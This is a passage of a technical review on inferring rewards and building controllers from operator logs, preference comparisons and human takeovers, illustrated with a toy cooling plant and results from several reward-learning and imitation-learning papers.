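The cost learned from 20 comparisons predicted choices better than random costs did, but the controller built from it took longer to settle. The test pairs came from the same kind of controller as the training pairs, whereas the new controller produced its own trajectories. With larger datasets, the controller settled faster, but average peak forces were more than twice the earlier limit. Krupa and colleagues note that a controller with an arbitrary learned cost may not be stable, so engineers have to establish stability separately.

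Comparisons take up people's time, and Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, reduce the number needed by adding a rough numerical measure. They tune the settings, ξ, of an automated car's trajectory planner. One version of their model assumes that

*g*_person(ξ) = ρ *g*_formula(ξ) + *d*(ξ)

where *g*_formula is a cheap approximate score, ρ is how strongly the person's judgement follows it, and *d* is a learned correction. Simulations supply many values of the formula, and a passenger's choices between pairs of settings supply the rest. The combination needed significantly fewer experiments with people than comparisons alone. For a plant, a reward inferred from the log could play the part of the formula, with operators' choices correcting it.

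### Refining a cloned policy with comparisons

A log can also provide the starting policy. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduce BRIDGE, which works as follows:

1. Clone a policy from the demonstrations, and estimate the dynamics from the same data.
2. Keep only policies whose trajectories are distributed similarly to the clone's, as measured by the Hellinger distance.
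3. From those, choose two policies whose comparison would be especially informative, run both, and ask an expert which trajectory is better.
4. Update the estimated preferences, discard policies that can no longer be the best, and return to step 3.

The method assumes that a person's score for a trajectory is a weighted sum of known features. Regret in each round is the average shortfall of the two policies compared with the best one. After *T* rounds and *n* demonstrations, total regret grows no faster than

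√*T* · √log(1 + *T*/*n*) + √*T* / √(*n* γ_min)

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. γ_min is the lowest probability, among the situations and actions that the expert ever reaches, of reaching one at a given time step. For a fixed *T*, the bound falls to zero as demonstrations accumulate. That is less surprising than it sounds, because the theorem assumes that the demonstrator follows the best policy, so perfect copying would already be enough. An operator's habitual mistakes fall outside the guarantee.

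The theoretical limit in the second step is also very loose. Suppose an operator of the example plant cools 69% of the time. For three-hour shifts and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives a radius of about 3 after 1,000 shifts. The Hellinger distance never exceeds 1.41, so the limit would exclude nothing until the log held roughly 4,000 shifts.

In two small discrete tasks and two simulated robots, BRIDGE had lower total regret than either cloning or learning from comparisons alone. The results depended on the radius, because a large one barely narrowed the search and a very small one could exclude the best policy. In a plant, a small radius keeps experiments close to familiar practice, which is safer but leaves less room to correct the operators' shared errors.

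### A controller that infers its operator's state

A controller can also adjust to the operator's current condition. Falcone (2026), in *Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator*, simulates people operating a remote arm. The aim is to give them a strong sense of embodiment, the feeling that the device is part of one's own body. Each second, the program uses gaze, pupil size and task success to update its estimate of the operator's embodiment and of whether that operator relies more on vision or on the felt position of the limbs. Every five seconds, the controller can change how much feedback the device returns and through which sense. Falcone specified the controller's goal by hand instead of learning it from a log.

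A tempting objective is to minimise the mismatch between what the operator expects to feel and what the device returns. Nobody can observe those expectations, so the naive version of the controller minimised the pupil's response, which in the simulation grows with the mismatch. But removing the feedback removes the mismatch too. The table covers 300 simulated operators, with embodiment measured over the last minute of a two-minute session:

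| Objective | Minimum feedback enforced | Embodiment (0 to 2) | Task success | Time at lowest feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (best fixed setting) | – | 0.73 | 82% | 0% |
| Task success and signs of embodiment | Yes | 1.68 | 90% | 0% |
| Small pupil response | No | 1.35 | 74% | 19% |
| Small pupil response | Yes | 1.60 | 81% | 0% |

For operators who relied only mildly on one sense, no setting completely removed the conflict. The naive controller kept their feedback at its lowest level for over a third of the session, and their task success fell to about 60%. Enforcing a minimum level prevented the worst of this but did not correct the controller's objective. With this minimum in place, the controller spent half of the last minute at the middle level, and task success stayed well below 90%.

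Falcone points out that the collapse follows from how the simulation works, so it illustrates the failure but doesn't show how often it would occur. The good result also depends on the signals. When the gaze measure carried no information about which sense the operator relied on, but the program used it as if it did, nearly all the benefit disappeared. A simple threshold rule on that one measure reached 1.63 when the measure was reliable. All the operators were synthetic, and Falcone says that studies with people must first establish what the signals measure.

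### Optimisation pressure

Training a policy means searching for actions with high learned reward, so it tends to find actions whose reward is overestimated. Suppose that 100 actions are equally good, and that the learned reward for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The action with the highest learned reward is then overrated by about 2.5 on average, compared with about 1.5 if there are only ten actions. A wider search therefore finds larger errors, even when the learned reward is equally accurate.

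In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that optimising a wrongly identified reward drove policies into situations unlike those in the training data, where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low. Irrelevant features, noisy preference labels and missing information about the state could all make the problem worse.

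Longer training can expose errors that don't appear in a short run. With the repaired rewards from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, longer training gave equal or better results for traffic and a simulated pandemic, but eventually made an insulin controller for diabetes patients worse. The Arctic ship policy that learned to loiter followed the same pattern.

A policy trained alongside a learned reward can perform well even when that reward trains new policies poorly. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney et al., 2023) trained a simulated running robot while learning its reward from computer-generated comparisons. The robot got between 1 and 8 million practice steps, with the number of comparisons held fixed. With more practice, the original policy improved, but new policies trained on the frozen reward did worse. This pattern did not appear in the paper's small grid tasks.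 The researchers suspect that the robot comparisons came to cover mostly good running, so the reward gave poor guidance to a policy that had not yet learned to run. A log made by skilled operators probably also has too few examples of poor decisions.

### Low average error does not guarantee low regret

Fluri and colleagues prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a sufficiently low average error on the data guarantees low regret, but how low the error must be depends on the data. For any fixed error, there are realistic datasets for which a reward that accurate still leads to a bad policy.

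For example, suppose the purge occurs once in 10,000 logged hours, and the learned reward is off by 6.5 for the purge and correct everywhere else. The average error over the log is 0.00065, but the new policy purges every hour, and its true total reward is 50 lower than that of constant cooling.

A simple bound shows what a guarantee requires. If no reward is wrong by more than *e*, no policy's total can be wrong by more than *e*/(1 − γ). Choosing the policy with the highest learned total can therefore lose at most twice that. An average error of ε allows an error of at most ε/*d* in any one place, where *d* is the share of the data from the rarest combination of state and action. Together these give

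regret ≤ 2ε / ( (1 − γ) *d* )

With one purge in 10,000 hours, the bound guarantees a regret below 1 only if the average error is below 0.000005. If a possible action never appears in the log, *d* is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

The usual remedy is regularisation, which subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference policy such as a clone. Fluri and colleagues prove that similar problems remain. With a common penalty based on KL divergence, weighted at 1, the new policy's probability for an action is proportional to the clone's probability multiplied by exp(*Q*). Suppose the clone purges once in 10,000 hours and otherwise cools. A learned reward of +0.5 for purging now does almost no harm, because the new policy purges in only about 0.04% of hours. But if the learned reward is +9, the new policy purges in 69% of hours, even though the learned reward's average error on the log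 is still only 0.0015.

Making the action rarer does not close this gap, because the reward needed to overcome the penalty grows with the logarithm of the rarity, while the largest error possible for a fixed average error grows in proportion to it. Regularisation still helps against moderate errors, but it cannot turn a good average score into a guarantee unless something else limits the reward's error on rare actions.

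### Checks before use

An engineer can test for these failures by freezing the reward and training several new policies on it from different random starts, with different algorithms and for longer than planned. A plant has no true reward to score the policies with, so the engineer would compare measurable outcomes, such as energy use and alarms, and ask operators to review sample runs. If the policies behave very differently from one another, or get worse with more training, the reward is not ready.

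Training several reward networks and averaging them sometimes helps, although it cannot remove an error that all the networks share. McKinney and colleagues tested this on a two-room task. Single networks sometimes gave a high reward to parts of the room that the data rarely covered, and some newly trained policies earned almost nothing. With an average of five networks, every newly trained policy did at least as well as the original.

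It also helps to list the states and actions that earn the new policy most of its learned reward, and to count how often each occurs in the log. At the example plant, all of the reward would come from an action seen once in 10,000 hours. For rewards that take images as input, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) uses saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. In a simple grid task, a map suggested that the network had learned a different rule from the true one, although the two agreed closely on the training data. Policies trained on the learned and true rewards did almost equally well in two of the environments, but the learned reward would also have led a policy towards an object that destroyed the goal.

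When several rewards remain plausible, the controller can allow for the bad ones. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, start from a posterior over reward functions, such as one from Bayesian IRL, and look for the policy that maximises

λ E[ *V*^π ] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[ *V*^π ]

where *V*^π is the policy's value, which depends on the reward function. The first term is the policy's average value over the posterior. The second, conditional value at risk, is its average over the worst cases, which make up a share 1 − α of the posterior. At λ = 1 only the average counts, and at λ = 0 only the worst cases do.

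Suppose that engineers have fitted the vent to the example plant, that cooling costs 1, and that the penalty for a hot hour is 2 with 80% probability and 3 with 20%:

| Policy | Value if penalty is 2 | Value if penalty is 3 | Average | Worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cool | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Always wait | −9 | −13.5 | −9.9 | −13.5 |

Waiting is slightly better on average but much worse if the operator strongly dislikes heat. With α = 0.8, the controller cools unless λ is above about 0.97.

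Brown and colleagues applied the method to a factory that must decide when to replace ageing parts. They sampled 2,000 reward functions from assumed costs. The policy optimized for the average reward never replaced anything, while the policy optimized for the worst 1% sometimes replaced parts in middle age and always did so in the oldest state. Policies between these two had slightly lower average value than the first but much better worst cases.

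Whoever builds the controller has to decide what counts as a bad outcome. In a grid where the demonstration avoided red cells, the policy with the best worst-case value took a shortcut through one, because ordinary cells might also carry penalties. When the researchers measured value relative to the demonstrator's, the cautious policy avoided red cells completely. For an operator's log, the relative measure is more conservative because it treats any departure into unfamiliar states as a risk.

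The original method solves a linear program, which requires discrete states and known dynamics. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends it to continuous control. Brown and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safety. It protects only against reward functions in the posterior, so if every sampled function scores a purge at +0.5, the worst case is also +0.5 and the controller will still purge.

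## When conditions differ from those in the log

The emergency purge was risky because operators had almost never used it, so the log held little evidence about it. Any difference between the situations in the log and those the controller meets is called distribution shift. It can arise in four ways:

- The controller visits states that the operator avoided, such as hot hours at a plant whose operator always cooled.
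- The dynamics change, for example when engineers fit a vent.
- The operators or their aims change, for example when a new manager cares more about saving energy.
- The controller alters the data it later learns from, because its own actions fill the log once it is running.

Knowing the operator's reward can help in unfamiliar states or under new dynamics, because a controller can use the reward to replan. It doesn't help if the operator's aims have changed, and retraining on the controller's own decisions can distort the learned reward.

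### How small copying errors compound

Suppose the operator of the example plant cools every hour, so the log contains only normal hours. A cloned policy copies this but waits by mistake in 1% of normal hours. It has no training data on hot hours, so its choice there is arbitrary. If it waits in hot hours too, one mistake leaves the plant hot for the rest of the run. Starting from normal, this clone averages 2.6 hot hours in a day and 86 in a week, so a run seven times as long has 34 times as many. A clone that made the same mistakes in normal hours but always cooled a hot plant would average 0.2 hot hours in a day and 1.7 in a week.

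*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a clone errs with probability ε in the states the operator visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1, the clone's total cost over *T* steps can exceed the operator's by as much as *T*²ε. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives a worst-case limit for discounted problems that grows with 1/(1 − γ)², so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the limit by 100.

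Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), runs the clone, asks the operator for the right action in every state the clone reached, adds the answers to the data and retrains. After several rounds, the data cover the states that the clone's mistakes lead to. The excess cost then grows roughly as *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the operator takes over afterwards. In the example plant, a single wait leads to only one hot hour if the operator then cools, so *u* is small. If one wrong turn can run a ship aground, *u* is large and the guarantee is much weaker.

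*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that errors need not grow this fast, even without extra help from the operator. It studied clones trained to maximise the log-probability of the recorded actions. This objective limits the chance that a clone departs from the operator anywhere in a trajectory, whereas the older analysis used the average error per step. If the operator always acts the same way in the same state, the clone's shortfall in reward then grows in proportion to *T*, not *T*². Relative to the reward available, clones of a simulated walking robot and an Atari player did no worse on longer tasks.

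The proof assumes that the clone can represent the operator's policy exactly and uses the same policy at every step. Real logs often violate the first assumption by omitting information the operator used. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that errors did grow strongly with task length when clones could not observe everything their expert could. The paper suggests that this difference in what they observe may matter more than a shortage of data.

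Continuous actions, such as valve settings, are harder still. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a clone's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert and the process are both smooth and stable. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a growth factor of 2^*T* for a task of *T* steps, and shows that committing to several actions at a time reduces it. In a 24-step task, committing to four actions at a time reduces the factor from about 17 million to about 16,000. Choosing each action from an earlier state has the same effect. These are worst cases. In the robot tests in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), compounding errors were significant only with the smallest dataset, which had 100 demonstrations.

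A controller that plans with the true costs would not get stuck in the example plant, because it can calculate that cooling is best in a hot hour even though the log contains no hot hours. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) makes the same point about Go. A program trained to imitate a strong player may reach a losing position unlike any in its training data, while a program that has inferred the aim of winning can find a way to recover by trial and error.

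But this requires a simulator or dynamics model that is accurate in the unfamiliar states, and a reward that is correct in them. A neural reward fitted to a log without hot hours could give those hours any score. Much of the benefit comes from practising in the simulator, not from the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when dynamics are deterministic and the models can represent the expert, the guarantees for cloning and IRL agree up to logarithmic factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents a reward-based method with the same quadratic worst case as cloning, although the method's practice runs can show which mistakes compound.

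### An upgrade that makes cooling unnecessary

Suppose engineers upgrade the example plant so that waiting keeps a normal plant normal. A hot plant stays hot until someone cools it. The old log shows constant cooling, which all the models in the table explain perfectly. The last column gives the true discounted cost of each model's decisions, starting from a normal hour:

| Model learned from the old log | Decision in a normal hour | True cost after the upgrade |
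|---|---|---|
| True costs: 2 for a hot hour, 1 for cooling | Wait | 0 |
| Costs of 4 for a hot hour, 2.8 for cooling | Wait | 0 |
| Cost of 0.89 for a hot hour, none for cooling | Either | 0 to 10 |
| Bonus of 0.8 for cooling, no cost for heat | Cool | 10 |
| Cloned policy | Cool | 10 |

The reward for cooling itself does no better than the clone, because it rewards the controller for cooling indefinitely, even though cooling no longer achieves anything.

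This upgrade requires less knowledge of the operator's preferences than the vent did. The right decision about the vent depended on the size of the penalty for heat, but here it depends only on whether cooling has some cost, which an electricity bill can show. A log from operators who understood the upgraded plant would also rule out the cooling-lover.

### When the aims change

Recalculating with an old reward cannot correct for new aims. If the price of electricity triples, an hour of cooling in the original plant costs 3 but still prevents a discounted loss of only 1.8, so the operator should now wait, but a controller with a frozen reward keeps cooling. An engineer who has kept the price as a separate term can update it from the electricity bill, but cannot learn a new manager's tolerance of heat that way.

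An analyst can look for such changes by comparing recent records with the dynamics model's predictions of the next state and the preference model's predictions of the operators' choices. If the next states still match but the choices don't, the operators' aims or beliefs have probably changed. After the price rise, for example, a soft operator would cool in 23% of hours instead of 69%, a difference that would usually show up in a single day's records. The check works only if operators still make some of the decisions.

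### Features that coincide with what matters

A reward can also fail in new conditions because it depends on the wrong features. Suppose a noisy fan runs whenever the example plant is hot. A penalty of 2 for fan noise then fits the log as well as a penalty of 2 for heat. If engineers install a silent fan, a controller that uses the noise penalty is no longer penalized when the plant is hot, so it waits every hour. Its true discounted cost is 18 instead of 10.

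Researchers call this causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from the video game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right during training, so a program can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin.

Tien and colleagues produced the problem deliberately in three simulated robot tasks. They generated 52,326 comparisons of trajectories from a known reward, trained a neural reward on them, and then trained a new policy on the learned reward:

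| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, fast joint movement correlated slightly with reward in the training data, so the robot folded its arm and spun. In the feeding task, nearly all training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward rose as the signed distance between spoon and mouth fell, and this distance becomes negative behind the head, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth.

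These rewards came from comparisons, but an operator's log can contain the same coincidences, and accuracy on held-out decisions would not reveal them. In one test, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to a worse policy than one with 98.5%. Tien and colleagues measured the EPIC distance between learned rewards and the true reward. On the training data, rewards learned from noisy answers were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect answers, but they were farther from it on the states that the new policies visited.

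Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It did not help with feeding, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth was relevant but the reward used it wrongly. The scratching task succeeded only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched. In a preliminary test, penalising the policy for leaving the training data worsened its performance.

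An encoder can have the same fault. If heat and fan noise always occur together, a contrastive loss doesn't favor encoding one over the other, and any reward built on the encoding has the same ambiguity. The analyst could form matched pairs by randomly altering the fan-noise reading so that the encoder learns to ignore it, but this requires knowing in advance that the noise doesn't matter.

### Using language to pick out what matters

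People can often say what matters more easily than they can demonstrate it in every situation. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use short instructions to guide reward learning for a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The robot's state has 19 numbers, including the positions of these objects. The method has three steps:

1. If an instruction is vague, such as "stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and infers what the person meant, such as "stay away from the laptop".
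2. A language model marks which of the 19 numbers are relevant to the clarified instruction.
3. The program trains a reward by maximum-entropy IRL, with a penalty if changing an irrelevant number changes the reward.

The penalty for a state *s* is

λ Σ (1 − *m*ⱼ) | *r*(*s*ʲ) − *r*(*s*) |

where *m*ⱼ is 1 if number *j* is relevant and 0 if not, *s*ʲ is the same state with random noise added to that number, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the example plant, penalties of 1 for heat and 1 for fan noise fit the log as well as a penalty of 2 for heat alone. If an operator has said "don't let it overheat", altering the fan reading changes the reward under the first explanation but not the second, so training favours the second.

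Deleting the numbers marked irrelevant would be simpler, but it worked poorly when the language model marked the wrong ones. With the penalty, the program can still use a wrongly marked number if the demonstrations strongly support using it. In simulation, a method that used the instruction only as an extra input needed about 4.7 times as much data to reach similar performance.

Hwang and colleagues also collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, covering 50 preferences. For preferences absent from training, the gap between the trajectories selected using their reward and the best available was 44.8% smaller than with the older method, or 59.4% smaller with perfect relevance marks. However, the program only chose from a fixed set of test trajectories. This puts much less optimisation pressure on the reward than training a new policy, which is how Tien and colleagues found the faults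 in their rewards.

The language model clarified vague instructions correctly 76.4% of the time. Clarification raised the share of marked numbers that were relevant from 53% to 71%, but the share of relevant numbers that the model marked fell from 91% to 88%. A missed number could matter a lot if it describes a hazard that nobody mentioned. In an MIT article about the work, *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* (Shipps, 2026), Hwang gives the example of a factory robot that has to steer around shelves while placing items in boxes. An engineer could enforce such requirements with constraints instead of relying on the language model's judgement.

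Logs from plants and ships rarely come with instructions, though shift notes and handover messages might serve instead. The feeding robot's reward misused a feature that any sensible instruction would mark as relevant, so marking relevant features would not have fixed the problem.

### Carrying a reward to new dynamics

*ConTraIRL*, a method from June 2026, tries to separate what a machine can do from what its operator wants. It is designed for cases where the machine and the goal are each familiar but their combination is new. For example, an operator may have run a pump fast with an old motor and slowly with a new one, and now needs to run it fast with the new motor.

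The method has one encoder for dynamics and one for goals. Contrastive training pulls together the dynamics encodings of expert states that have the same dynamics but different goals, and does the reverse for goal encodings. In both cases, the states must come from the same phase of the task, such as starting up or running. For a new combination, the reward at each step is

*r*(*s*) = *z*_dynamics · *z̄*_dynamics + *z*_goal · *z̄*_goal

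where each *z* is an encoding of the current state and each *z̄* is the average encoding of expert states with the same dynamics or the same goal, in the same phase.

On four simulated robots with some legs or joints disabled, policies trained on this reward earned 93% to 97% of the expert's return in new combinations. The best older method on each robot earned 89% to 92%. In harder simulated tasks with an assistive robot arm, the new method succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 31% for the next best. Using one encoder for both factors cut the return on the four-legged robot from 93% to 27% of the expert's.

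These results depend on labels for each state's dynamics, goal and phase, and on giving the program 20% of the states from an expert trajectory in the new combination. On a running robot, the program's return fell from 95% of the expert's to 53% when it received only 10% of those states, and to 4% when it received none. To use the method in a plant, someone would therefore already have to be running the new combination well. An upgrade with effects that no earlier log contains would be outside the method's scope.

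The encodings also did not fully separate goal from dynamics. A simple classifier could identify the goal from the dynamics encoding 43.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and the dynamics from the goal encoding 34.5% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A reward built on these encodings could still depend partly on the wrong factor.

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, need no expert on the new machine. Their method, published in May, uses a log of the operator's decisions on the old machine and a log of how the new machine responds to actions, whoever chose them. The dynamics, the discount factor and the consistency of choices can all differ between the two. The method assumes that:

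- the same reward applies to both machines
- the operator followed a soft policy on the old one
- both logs cover the situations that matter for the new policy
- the analyst can fix the reward of an anchor in every state

The obvious approach is to estimate the reward from the old log and then plan for the new machine as if the estimate were exact. Any fitting error from the first stage then goes directly into the plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve the Bellman equations for both machines together. Let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be the amounts by which the fitted values for the old and new machines fail to satisfy their equations. Near the solution, the combined method in effect tries to make

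*b*₂ + *K b*₁

equal to zero, where *K* converts errors in the old machine's equations into errors in the reward. If the fitted values for the old machine make a reward too high, *b*₂ rises and *K b*₁ falls by the same amount, so the error cancels. Errors in the estimated dynamics remain.

Hao and colleagues tested this in a sepsis simulator with 128 states and eight treatments, using 2,500 expert episodes from the original dynamics and 25,000 ordinary episodes from altered ones. In the main comparison, the average squared error in the new state values fell from 83.4 with the two-stage approach to 6.7. But regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, because the two-stage approach already chose nearly the same treatments. The more accurate values would still be useful for predicting costs.

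The choice of anchor matters more than which of the two estimation approaches is used. For example, fixing the reward for waiting at zero produces the reward of an operator who loves cooling, so after the upgrade the controller would cool forever, no matter how much data it had.

Both transfer methods used simulated experts. The Arctic study froze rewards learned from real voyages, but it trained new policies for the same waters.

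### Learning from takeovers

Operators who supervise a controller usually take over when they dislike what it is doing. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) uses both the takeovers and the periods without them. The method treats the controller's actions as good enough while the operator leaves it alone. It treats a takeover as a sign that the situation had become bad, and the operator's actions as examples of how to recover. It therefore constrains the action values to be above a threshold when the operator does nothing and below it when the operator steps in.

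This requires much less work than DAgger, which needs a correct action for every state the controller visits. In driving tests, including one with a real robot, the program learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples (about one minute) of expert control.

But takeovers are late and noisy evidence. Suppose a tank warms by one degree a minute. Its operator wants to keep it below 90 degrees but takes three minutes to notice and respond. The takeover comes at 93 degrees, so the program treats the three minutes above 90 as acceptable. An operator who isn't watching appears to approve of everything. Spencer and colleagues note that delayed responses and over-correction are known problems when people label a machine's actions without controlling it. Letting people decide when to step in reduces the need for constant alertness but doesn't remove it. An analyst could leave out the last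 few minutes before each takeover instead of counting them as approval.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a method meant to help people take over from a controller earlier. It displays where the controller's current action would lead over the next second, so the person can step in before anything goes wrong. It then assumes that the person's action would also be better than the controller's in each of the next few predicted states. Training on these pairs of actions uses the same kind of loss as contrastive preference learning, plus a behavioral cloning term on the person's recorded actions.

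In a driving simulator with real human supervision, the methods that learned from takeovers each had 10,000 steps of driving:

| Method | Steps driven by a person | Success in new traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 20,000 | 0% |
| Spencer and colleagues' method | 6,900 | 1% |
| Best earlier takeover method | 4,900 | 46% |
| Predictive preference learning | 2,900 | 76% |
| Human expert | – | 95% |

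The 1% for the 2020 method is a warning against generalising from its one-minute result to harder driving.

Applying one correction to more predicted states gives more training data but also more wrong labels, since a swerve that avoids a car now may be a mistake a moment later. In the driving test, four steps, or 0.4 seconds, worked best. The method assumes that the person always knows and performs the best correction. If nobody told the operators of the upgraded plant that cooling was no longer necessary, they would take over to cool the plant, and the controller would learn to waste energy.

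### Retraining on the controller's own decisions

Once a controller is running, the log mixes its decisions with the operators'. Suppose the controller always cools the original example plant and makes 90% of the decisions, while operators cool in 69% of the remaining hours. Cooling then occurs in 97% of all logged hours. An analyst who treated every decision as an operator's, with cooling known to cost 1, would raise the estimated penalty for a hot hour from 2 to 4.9. A controller using the new estimate would keep cooling after engineers fitted the vent, even though the operators' true costs favour waiting.

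Using only the takeovers could lead to the opposite error. If operators step in only when they want to wait, every decision the log records for them is a wait, and the analyst would conclude that they hardly mind heat. The analyst needs a record of who chose each action, and either a model of when operators step in or regular periods when they run the plant themselves.
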